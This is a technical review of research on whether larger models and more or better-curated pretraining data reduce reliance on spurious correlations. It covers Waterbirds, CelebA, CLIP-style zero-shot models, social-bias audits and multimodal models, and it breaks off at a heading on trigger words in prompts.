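*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the flat results on CelebA were partly due to the choice of model and the dataset's class imbalance. CelebA has 5.7 times as many people without blond hair as with it, Waterbirds has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, and CivilComments has almost eight times as many harmless comments as toxic ones. Balancing the classes requires only class labels, so it can be done even when the shortcut is unknown.

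LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of the image network ConvNeXt-V2 (3.4 to 88 million parameters) and five sizes of the language model BERT (4 to 109 million). With a suitable balancing method, increasing model size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12% among models that fitted all their training data and by up to 40% among those that did not (presumably percentage points). Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as model size increased, and it fell most steeply on the CivilComments dataset.

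On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept rising with model size after the models could fit every training example. On CivilComments, it fell slightly after that point. On MultiNLI, whose three classes are already balanced, no version of BERT fitted the whole training set, and accuracy rose strongly with size. When the team repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiment with balanced classes, size helped more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but the trend stayed flat, so the type of network seems to matter too.

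The suitable way to balance the classes depends on which class contains the small group. Discarding examples from the larger class works well on CelebA, where it removes about 114,000 images of people without blond hair and keeps all 1,387 images of blond men, raising their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. The same method does harm on Waterbirds because the larger class includes the images of landbirds on water, which it cuts from 184 to about 56.

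The alternative is to keep all the data and show the smaller class more often, or give it more weight. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under both methods rose early in training and then collapsed. LaBonte and colleagues believe the models overfitted to the few minority examples they saw repeatedly, as the memorisation account would also predict. Discarding some of the larger class and also repeating the smaller one worked best on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%), while discarding alone worked best on CelebA (74.1%).

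They describe the 2020 experiments as ordinary training on imbalanced classes, but the harmful trend in those experiments appeared under the weighted objective. Their own results therefore contradict the earlier ones less than they seem to. In both studies, giving a few examples more weight worked poorly for models that could memorise them, and removing majority examples often helped.

Balancing the classes does not make the groups equally accurate. To explain the remaining differences, LaBonte and colleagues propose what they call spectral imbalance. They took the feature vector that the network computes for each example just before its last layer, and calculated the covariance matrix of these vectors for each group. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, measures how far the examples spread along the direction in which they vary most. For each class $y$, they compared the minority group with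 the majority group:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{\lambda_1(\text{minority group of } y)}{\lambda_1(\text{majority group of } y)}$$

This ratio was at least 1 for every class in all four datasets, except in one run on CelebA. For example, the features of waterbirds on land are more scattered than those of waterbirds on water, so a boundary that fits the compact group is likely to leave some of the scattered group on the wrong side. The class with the highest ratio usually also had the largest difference in accuracy between its groups.

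There are reasons to doubt that this correlation is causal. The group with the largest eigenvalue did not always have the lowest accuracy. The formula also uses training examples, and estimates of the largest eigenvalue tend to be too high for small samples, so some of the difference may reflect group size. The team measured the ratio on only one small model per dataset, so we don't know whether the imbalance is smaller in larger models.

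### Learning from a few counterexamples

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) offer a more specific explanation of what pretraining adds. They examined a shortcut in MultiNLI that doesn't involve negation. If all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first, the second usually follows from the first. The HANS test set contains pairs that break this rule. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists", although it contains every word of that sentence.

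They ran the same kind of test on question pairs from the website Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Pairs made of the same words are usually paraphrases in this data, but a test set called PAWS contains pairs in which swapping words changes the meaning. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
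|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT Base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT Large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Tripling the number of parameters raised BERT's score on HANS by about 9 points and RoBERTa's by 3. Switching from BERT Base to RoBERTa Base, which has the same architecture, raised the score by almost 12 points. Neither change helped much on PAWS, where the pretrained models did about as badly as a model with no pretraining.

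Tu and colleagues traced the improvement on HANS to counterexamples in the training data. Among the 393,000 MultiNLI training pairs, 727 have a second sentence made entirely of words from the first but are not labeled "follows". To test whether these mattered, the researchers removed pairs without that label, starting with those whose sentences shared the most words, and fine-tuned the models again.

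Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more of these pairs. When they had removed 6.4% of the training data, or about 25,000 pairs, most pretrained models were close to chance and no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random left accuracy on HANS unchanged. RoBERTa Large did slightly better than the others, so model size and pretraining data helped a little, but not enough to make up for the missing counterexamples.

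The type of counterexample also mattered. HANS has three categories, and 85% of the 727 counterexamples in the training data belong to one of them, in which the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order. BERT Base was most accurate in that category, scoring 75.8%, compared with 59.1% and 52.7% in the other two.

In a second experiment, Tu and colleagues removed far fewer examples. Training BERT on several related datasets at once had raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples (0.06% of the training set) from the Quora data lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. The benefit of the additional datasets therefore depended largely on a few hundred counterexamples in the Quora data.

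The number of exceptions a model needs depends on how hard they are to learn. Models trained directly on examples from the two test sets quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but only approached 90% on PAWS after almost 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are more than twice as long as HANS sentences and have more complicated grammar. The 247 PAWS-like pairs in the Quora data were probably too few for that task.

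Exceptions also take longer to learn. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples stopped rising after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when average accuracy levels off therefore loses some of the benefit of pretraining. This improvement with longer training contrasts with the collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, perhaps because the models in those experiments were trained repeatedly on the same few exceptions.

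### Features and the last layer

Tu and colleagues concluded that pretrained models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from the task data, but such models can still represent the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images, so the background perfectly predicted the label. The model's worst-group accuracy on normal test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the background with plain grey, this accuracy rose to 94%, about the same as for a network trained on balanced data.

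The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues corrected this by replacing the last layer with a new one fitted to a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. For Waterbirds, this set has 532 images, 133 from each group.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
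| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The smaller gains on text may mean that BERT's features separate core from spurious information less cleanly, or that the text tasks are harder. A model may also fail to learn the core feature. The team trained a small network from scratch on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. A new last layer could not distinguish cars from trucks well if the digit had predicted the label perfectly during training, but it could if the digit had been wrong in 1% of the training images.

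A pretrained network that already represents birds and backgrounds needs only enough counterexamples to learn which of the two to use, whereas a network that still has to learn what a bird looks like needs many images. A few hundred counterexamples can be enough for the pretrained network if they are labeled correctly.

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, asked whether good enough features would make the balanced set unnecessary. They froze 18 pretrained networks and fitted a last layer to the ordinary Waterbirds training set, in which 5% of the images are exceptions. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet alone, on SWAG (a larger collection of pictures with hashtags) alone, or on SWAG and then ImageNet. These are some of the results.

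| Frozen network | Pretraining | Worst group | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 61.2% | 79.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 69.7% | 85.1% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 67.1% | 84.2% |
| RegNetY-16GF | ImageNet | 64.6% | 82.7% |
| RegNetY-16GF | SWAG | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| ViT-B-16 | SWAG, then ImageNet | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| ViT-L-16 | SWAG, then ImageNet | 87.1% | 94.1% |
| ViT-H-14 | SWAG, then ImageNet | 90.1% | 95.2% |

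When models were pretrained on ImageNet alone, size stopped helping at ResNet-50. Switching one network, RegNetY-16GF, to broader pretraining data raised its worst-group accuracy by 16 points, about twice as much as any ResNet gained from size. With the broader data, size helped again, and the largest vision transformer (ViT) reached 90.1% without any balancing. Its worst-group accuracy was 5 points below its overall accuracy, compared with 10 points for the smallest ViT.

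Mehta and colleagues chose their training settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which required group labels for that set. They also tested only Waterbirds. Even so, the results suggest that the benefit of a larger network depends on how much it can learn from its pretraining data.

### Newer models

All of these experiments used small models by today's standards. The largest model that LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned had 109 million parameters, and today's language models have thousands of times as many. Newer results are less systematic, but they suggest a more complicated relationship between model size and reliance on spurious correlations.

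*$A^2$* (2026), a paper on how well vision transformers locate objects, tests classifiers built on DINOv2, a family of image models pretrained without labels. In the training set, every cat was indoors and every dog outdoors, and the test set reversed the pairing. A classifier that used only the setting would therefore score 0%. Worst-group accuracy was 56.0% for the model with 21 million parameters, 68.2% with 86 million, 79.2% with 300 million and 76.8% with 1.1 billion.

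The training set had no counterexamples, yet the larger models mostly classified the animal correctly. This is a partial exception to the conclusion Tu and colleagues reached for language. When both cues fit the training data perfectly, pretraining seems to influence which one the classifier uses, and up to a point larger models rely more on the animal. But cats and dogs are easy for any modern image model, and even in the best DINOv2 result here, a fifth of the worst group was misclassified. The same shortcut might be much harder to avoid in a task that pretraining covered less well.

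Language models show less of a pattern. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters after further training on data with 10% or 90% spurious examples. On one instruction-following task, when the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers, accuracy rose from 37.4% for the smallest model to 42.4% for the largest with 10% spurious examples, but only from 35.8% to 38.2% with 90%.

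When the models learned by imitating example answers, the method closest to ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy at the high share of shortcut data fell slightly with size, from 33.8% to 31.4%. With a third method, the 3-billion-parameter model did best and the 8-billion-parameter model did worst. These results are weak evidence of any trend because the differences are small and the smallest model belongs to a later release than the other two. They do show that a 70-billion-parameter model can gain little from its size when most of its task data contain the shortcut.

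### What a student would need

Correctly labeled counterexamples are the most dependable way to stop a strong model from relying on a shortcut. If the model is well pretrained, a few may be enough. The 56 waterbirds on land could be enough for a large model with broad pretraining, and the 532 balanced images were enough for a ResNet-50 with a new last layer.

A weak supervisor may mislabel these images in particular. If it labels 60% of the 56 images of waterbirds on land correctly, only about 34 still count as counterexamples. If it labels by background alone, none do, and the groups can no longer be balanced because no training image with a land background is labeled "waterbird".

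## Zero-shot models: parameters, data quantity and curation

A zero-shot model has not been trained on the task, so any shortcut it uses must come from pretraining. Zero-shot tests therefore show directly whether larger models rely less on shortcuts learned in pretraining.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that match images with text. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. The researchers measured accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. For UrbanCars, they counted an image as a city car if it matched "a photo of a compact car", or the same phrase with "sports" or "sedan" in place of "compact", better than it matched phrases about trucks, jeeps and pickups.

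They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if a higher value of one quantity always goes with a higher value of the other, and 0 if there is no such tendency.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition, somewhat better on blond men, and no better on cars in misleading surroundings. Three of the strongest models scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet, but they scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the worst UrbanCars group.

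### Changing only the size

Larger models often have better training data too, so the correlations reflect several causes. To isolate the effect of size, Sarridis and colleagues found 11 sets of models that differed in size but shared a model family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which the model divides an image). Across the 26 pairs of smaller and larger models in these sets, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on the worst group in CelebA and 4.2 points lower on the worst group in UrbanCars.

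The CelebA result suggests that the correlation of 0.48 came largely from other things that change with size, since it disappeared when only size changed. But none of the 11 sets includes a very small model. Four start at "large", which has over 400 million parameters, and two start at an even bigger size. If there is a benefit from growing from small to medium, it might not show up in these pairs.

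The average loss of 4.2 points on UrbanCars is weak evidence that larger models do worse. Worst-group accuracy rose in 12 pairs, fell in 13 and stayed the same in one. The 26 pairs also overlap, because they are drawn from only 29 models. Nine pairs come from SigLIP and SigLIP2, two families trained on Google's WebLI collection, and these lost 14.9 points on average. The other 17 pairs gained an average of 1.5 points.

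| Model family and training data | UrbanCars worst group, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0%, 78.4% |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 48.0%, 26.8%, 55.6% |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 52.8%, 79.2%, 58.4% |
| SigLIP, WebLI-10B | 61.6%, 36.8% |
| SigLIP2, WebLI-10B | 82.4%, 34.4%, 50.4% |

Reliance on the surroundings seems unlikely to jump up and down like this as models grow. Another possible cause of the swings is that nobody adjusts a zero-shot classifier's threshold. Suppose a model adds 3 points to the "city" score for a city car and subtracts 3 for a country car, then adds or subtracts 1 each for the background and the second object. It labels the car a city car if the total is positive. A city car in wholly rural surroundings scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and is labeled correctly. Now suppose the prompts for country cars, which mention trucks, match all photographs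 slightly better, lowering every total by 1.5 points. The same car now scores −0.5, and accuracy in its group falls from 100% to 0%, although the surroundings have as much influence as before.

When Sarridis and colleagues switched to a standard set of 80 prompt templates, the correlation with UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19 for parameters and from 0.41 to 0.49 for the amount of data. The correlation was still stronger for data, but the near-zero figure for parameters depends partly on prompt wording.

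UrbanCars is also limited as a test of real shortcuts because its images are synthetic, with cars and objects such as cows pasted onto backgrounds. Its categories are debatable too, since many people drive pickups in cities. When a model misclassifies a pickup pasted onto a street, it may have relied on the street or failed to identify the vehicle.

A breakdown by group gives better evidence about the cause. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and object both matched the car, 0.49 when only the background was misleading, 0.25 when only the object was, and 0.16 when both were. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.61 in all four groups. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at exploiting context. If larger models were only better at recognising cars, accuracy should rise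 with size in every group. If they also made more use of the surroundings, the two effects would add up when the surroundings matched the car and partly cancel when they did not, which fits these results. But a rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with size, not by how much. Comparing accuracy on the same car in different surroundings would be a better test.

### More data or better data

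The same study makes a stronger claim about data, attributing a 25-point difference on the worst UrbanCars group to curation alone. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on that group. Models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which has a similar number of examples but which the study classes as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of curation. Most of the DFNDR-2B models appear to belong to one family, MobileCLIP2, which averaged 80.1%, so the effects of the family and the dataset are hard to separate. DFNDR-2B also adds dataset reinforcement, in which other trained models supply extra captions and target outputs. Models trained on DFN-2B, which was filtered by the same general method but not reinforced, averaged 62.8%. On this comparison, about 16 of the 25 points came with reinforcement or the change of model family.

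The model sizes differ as well. The figures below are for CLIP models of the "base" size, with patches 16 or 32 pixels wide.

| Training data | Selection | Worst group, 16-pixel patches | Worst group, 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-400M | Curated | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| LAION-400M | Loosely filtered | 66.4% | 52.0% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | Curated | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| DataComp-1B | Filtered | 61.2% | 70.4% |
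| LAION-2B | Loosely filtered | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Described as unfiltered | 70.8% | 69.2% |

At this size, CommonCrawl-2.5B came second in both columns. Its low average comes from the three larger models, which scored 48.0%, 26.8% and 55.6%. The description of CommonCrawl-2.5B as "unfiltered" may also need checking, because the largest of these models scored 80.9% on ImageNet, while models trained on CommonPool-12.8B, an unfiltered collection about five times as large, averaged 74.7%.

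DataComp-1B is a closer match for CommonPool-1B, because it is a filtered selection from the same source. Models trained on DataComp-1B did much better than those trained on CommonPool-1B on ImageNet (77.3% against 54.0%) and on CelebA's worst group (81.1% against 52.7%). On UrbanCars, both sets of models averaged 62.0%, while models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, which is also curated, averaged only 49.7%. Models trained on some curated datasets had high worst-group accuracy, but curation did not guarantee it.

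Adding unfiltered CommonPool data improved average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars only up to about a billion examples. Accuracy rose from 21.2% with 13 million examples to 40.7% with 128 million and 62.0% with about a billion. With 12.8 billion, it was 60.8%, although ImageNet accuracy had risen by another 21 points. The models trained on 13 million examples scored only 3.8% on ImageNet, so much of the early gain probably came from learning to recognise objects at all.

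Models trained on the same data can also differ widely. Among those trained on WebLI, one SigLIP model with a 400-million-parameter image encoder scored 86.4% on UrbanCars, while a SigLIP2 model with an encoder of the same size scored 48.8%. Finer detail in the input helped more consistently. Switching from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered scores by 6.8 points on average, and increasing the image resolution raised them by 3.4. Both changes may simply affect how well a model can make out the car.

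### Predicting the label and predicting the spurious feature

In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict the label and then, in a separate prompt, the spurious feature. They used CLIP for images and Llama-2, an open language model, for text. Their CelebA task reverses the usual one, with gender as the label and hair colour as the spurious feature.

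| Dataset | Label, average | Label, worst group | Spurious feature, average | Spurious feature, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.0% | 59.4% | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 77.7% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| CivilComments | 85.8% | 59.3% | 92.7% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI | 84.8% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 92.4% |

CLIP identified the background correctly in at least 90% of images in every Waterbirds group, but in one group it identified only 59% of the birds correctly. The gap on CelebA was much smaller, so the severity of the problem varies between tasks even for the same model.

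Setlur and colleagues tested three sizes of CLIP on Waterbirds. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, they tested eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. As models grew, the robustness gap for the spurious feature shrank, while the gap for the label stayed the same or widened. They describe this as scale failing to improve robustness. But worst-group accuracy can rise even when the gap does not shrink, so larger models may still have improved on the exceptions.

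They also conclude that zero-shot models are no better than models trained on biased task data, but their results are more mixed. Worst-group accuracy was lower for zero-shot models than for ordinarily trained ones on Waterbirds (59.4% against 70.7%) and CivilComments (59.3% against 61.4%), but higher on CelebA (77.7% against 54.8%) and MultiNLI (76.5% against 67.3%). The text comparison also involves different models, because the zero-shot model was Llama-2 and the trained classifier used RoBERTa features.

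Adding an instruction to ignore the spurious feature had no consistent effect. It raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points on CelebA, 2 on Waterbirds and 1 on MultiNLI, but lowered it by 6 on CivilComments.

By contrast, when a last layer was trained on CLIP's features with group DRO, larger CLIP models had higher average and worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA. With a large CLIP model, this method reached 93.2% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 59.4% in zero-shot use.

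### What a model represents and what it does by default

The difference between those two scores comes from how CLIP makes a decision. The image encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$, and the text encoder turns each prompt $t$ into a vector $\omega(t)$. The classifier chooses "waterbird" if

$$\phi(x)^\top\left[\omega(t_{\text{waterbird}}) - \omega(t_{\text{landbird}})\right] > 0$$

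The image vector can contain precise information about both the bird and the background. The difference in brackets determines how much weight each receives. If the vector for "waterbird" is close to the vector for "water", the background will count heavily, even if the image encoder represents beaks and feet well. Group DRO keeps $\phi(x)$ and replaces the difference in brackets with weights learned from labelled images.

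A model's representation is the information its features contain, and its default decision is how it uses that information without training for the task. In these experiments, scale improved the representation but did not close the gap in the default decision. The same distinction explains why a new last layer could correct a fine-tuned ResNet-50's reliance on a background shortcut. The network's features already contained information about the birds.

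Setlur and colleagues turned this into a method. They asked the model to predict the spurious feature for every labelled training example, used the predictions to divide the examples into groups, and ran group DRO on those groups. The method needs correct task labels and a description of the spurious feature, but no group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CivilComments, both 2 points below group DRO with the true groups.

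The new method was also tested on chest X-rays, where chest drains can mislead models diagnosing a collapsed lung. GPT-4V, a multimodal model from OpenAI, labeled which of 2,400 X-rays showed a drain. On the worst of the resulting groups, a classifier trained in the usual way scored 51.8%, and the new method raised this to 68.6%. Errors in GPT-4V's labels affect both scores.

In zero-shot use, the class names determine which rule the model applies. When a student model learns from a weak supervisor, the pseudolabels largely determine the rule instead, so we cannot predict which rule the student will learn from the quality of its representation alone.

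### Why unlimited web data may not help

More pretraining data might be expected to correct the default decision, because a bigger collection contains more gulls in forests. Setlur and colleagues prove that this can fail in a simplified setting. Let the bird be $y$ and the background $c$, each $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. They agree with probability $p$. An image contains a core feature and a spurious feature:

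$$x_r = y + \text{noise of variance } \sigma_r^2, \qquad x_c = c$$

The background is therefore always clear, and the bird may be blurred. An image also contains random noise that has nothing to do with either. There are only four captions, all equally common: two name a type of bird and two name a background. Pretraining minimises

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\left[\phi(x)^\top\omega(t)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\left(\phi(x)^\top\omega(t)\right)^2\right]$$

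The first term falls when an image and its own caption have similar vectors. The second rises when images resemble captions drawn at random.

If $p$ is 0.95, the images captioned "waterbird" are almost the same as those captioned "water". The embedding has only two dimensions, and the best solution uses one for a value that is identical for all captions. The other dimension can separate water captions from land captions but cannot also separate birds from backgrounds, so "waterbird" and "water" get exactly the same vector.

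On the image side, the feature that lines up with this dimension is

$$\phi_2(x) = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+1}}\;x_r + \cos\theta\; x_c$$

The angle $\theta$ is below 45° and shrinks as the bird becomes noisier, which moves weight from the bird to the background. The background gets more weight because it varies less among images with the same caption and so separates the captions more cleanly.

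Now take a waterbird on land, where $x_c = -1$. The classifier answers "waterbird" only if $\phi_2(x)$ is positive, which requires

$$x_r > \cot\theta\,\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+1}$$

The right-hand side is greater than 1, while $x_r$ for a waterbird is 1 on average, so the classifier gets more than half of these birds wrong. The theorem states that when the core feature is noisy enough, the label classifier does worse than chance on the worst group, while the background classifier makes few errors in any group.

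This argument applies even with unlimited data, because the proof uses the whole distribution, as if the model had been pretrained on infinitely many pairs. Adding more photographs from the same source adds exceptions and ordinary images in the same proportion as before.

A simpler calculation shows why the proportion matters. With $p = 0.95$ and $\sigma_r = 1$, three possible rules have these accuracies.

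| Rule | Usual pairing | Exceptions | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Background only | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Most accurate combination of both | 99% | 32% | 96% |

No rule does better on average than the last one, but it gets two thirds of the exceptions wrong. When the bird is hard to make out, the background is good evidence, at odds of 19 to 1.

But the calculation also suggests that a larger model could improve by representing birds with less noise. If $\sigma_r$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the most accurate combination gets 90% of the exceptions right, with the same correlation in the data. The theorem excludes this possibility because it treats the noise as a fixed property of the images and both encoders as linear. Even with less noise, the theorem's two-dimensional classifier would get most exceptions wrong.

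The theorem's other assumptions are also strong: the pretraining data has the same correlation as the task, the background is free of noise, and there are only four captions. Real captions can mention a duck in a wood, which helps a model separate the bird from the background. In the proof, the same rule classifies both the label and the background. If that were true of CLIP, its 90.6% accuracy on backgrounds would imply at most about 9% accuracy on birds in the minority groups, where the background matches the wrong label, but it scored 59.4%. So the theorem gives a plausible reason for CLIP to rely on the background but greatly overstates how much it does.

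On this account, the mix of images matters more than their number once a dataset is large. This fits the UrbanCars results, which stay flat between 1 and 12.8 billion examples, and the earlier finding by Fang and colleagues that CLIP's robustness depends on which images it was trained on.

### Audits of social bias

Studies of social bias have also varied model size and data separately, but they usually measure associations for which no correct answer exists, such as whether a face looks like that of a "criminal". A shortcut, by contrast, causes errors on a task with a correct answer, such as identifying a person's hair colour. A model may have learned a social association without using it to classify hair colour. These studies are still relevant because they show how pretraining leaves unwanted associations in the features.

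*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compares OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, a public reproduction trained on LAION data. One of its measures is skew, the relative difference in how often a model assigns crime-related labels to men and women. If a model assigns them to 12% of one group and 8% of the other, the skew is 0.5. The study used two image sets, one of cropped faces and one of people in scenes.

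| Training data | Faces, small model | Faces, large model | Scenes, small model | Scenes, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 1.19 | 0.23 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 0.45 | 2.18 | 1.86 | 3.10 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 1.07 | 2.65 | 1.98 | 1.24 |

A larger model reduced this skew with OpenAI's data and usually increased it with LAION's. More LAION data increased it in three of the four comparisons. The skew can be unstable because it is a ratio of two small percentages, and the large OpenCLIP models gave crime-related labels to only 3% of the cropped faces. The paper is also inconsistent about how the data source affects gender bias. Its abstract attributes better gender fairness to LAION, but its results section reports that the LAION-trained OpenCLIP models were more gender-biased.

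Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, found a similar interaction between model size and data. They showed 597 standardised portraits to models trained on 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs and offered eight descriptions, including "human being" and "criminal". For the larger models, more data raised the probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. For the smaller models, it lowered these probabilities by 20% and 47%. More data made offensive non-human labels less likely. Only one of the eight descriptions was harmless, so the probabilities do not show how often a model would produce "criminal" in ordinary use.

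*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 131 CLIP models. It measured how closely the models associate groups of people, and things such as flowers and insects, with pleasant or unpleasant words and images. Training dataset was the best predictor of these associations, and architecture had little influence. Datasets filtered to improve performance tended to produce stronger associations, especially when a neural network did the filtering.

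Curation that selects clear, typical matches between images and captions could help a model recognise objects but also strengthen the usual associations between them. Ghate and colleagues found that models with a stronger link between flowers and pleasantness tended to perform better on ordinary tasks. A curator who wanted to weaken a shortcut would probably have to select exceptions to the usual associations, which is a different aim from raising ImageNet accuracy.

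All of these audits look for associations that researchers already suspected. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead searched for unexpected ones by checking which features were overrepresented among the images a model ranked highest. For the query "person", the model AIMv2 favoured smiling faces by 12 percentage points, while other models had different preferences. Of 15 associations that could be checked on a second set of faces, 14 had the same direction, so they probably came from the models rather than from one image collection.

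### Multimodal language models

CLIP-style models choose between fixed phrases, while newer multimodal language models answer questions about images in words and can reason before answering. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) tested whether the newer models still follow misleading cues. One example is a question about the weather in an image of a person carrying an umbrella in sunshine.

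The team started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o suggested which of these errors came from spurious correlations, and people accepted 194 of its suggestions. For each one, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question if at least one of three models did 30 points worse with the cue. The final set has 124 questions, each with ten synthetic images that contain the cue.

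On the original images, all 15 models they tested scored below random guessing (40.7%), and the best scored 37.9%. These are some of the results, with a set of ordinary questions for comparison.

| Model | Original images | Synthetic images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
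| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8% | 23.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |

Scores on the original images were low partly because the test included only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. This selection explains why GPT-4o was among the worst models on the original images and among the best on the synthetic ones. It also makes the test unsuitable for estimating how often such errors occur in normal use. Still, models that were not used to select the questions also scored below chance.

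The effect of model size is unclear. The larger Llama model was better on ordinary questions and worse on both kinds of misleading image. The larger Qwen model got five more of the 124 original questions right, but was no better on the synthetic images. GPT-4o did far better than its smaller version on the synthetic images. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so we cannot tell from these scores how current models would do.

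*Causal-HalBench* (2025), a similar test that changes the context around objects, reports that recent models such as Qwen2.5-VL can be markedly more susceptible to spurious correlations than older ones such as LLaVA-NeXT. It suggests larger training sets as the cause. But the models differ in many other ways, and Yang and colleagues found the opposite order. In their test, LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6) scored 15.3% on the original images, less than half the score of either Qwen2.5-VL model. On both tests, closed commercial models had no clear advantage over open ones.

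The distinction between representation and default decision seems to apply to these models too. When Yang and colleagues told models to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them, GPT-4o's score on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and the smaller Qwen model's rose from 37.9% to 51.6%. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score to 25.0% and left Qwen's unchanged. The models could evidently detect more of the relevant features than their default answers suggested. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on synthetic examples of some spurious correlations had a larger effect, raising its accuracy on unfamiliar ones from 35.2% to 78.4%. But its overall performance fell by 14%, perhaps because the same cues usually help on ordinary questions.

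## Larger language models and shortcuts in their prompts and training examples

A zero-shot model can only use shortcuts it learned in pretraining. But people often put a few solved examples in a language model's prompt, and the model picks up the task from these without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. The examples can contain a shortcut of their own. If every positive film review among them happens to end with the word "water", the model may call the next review that ends with "water" positive.

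Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, call shortcuts from pretraining "instinctive" and those from the prompt's examples "acquired". A model with an instinctive shortcut may, for instance, favour the first option in any list, whatever the examples show. Larger models are generally better at learning from a few examples, so they might also be better at learning a wrong rule from them. Song and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that larger models are more prone to both kinds of shortcut, but experiments on acquired shortcuts have not consistently shown this.

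### Trigger words in the prompt

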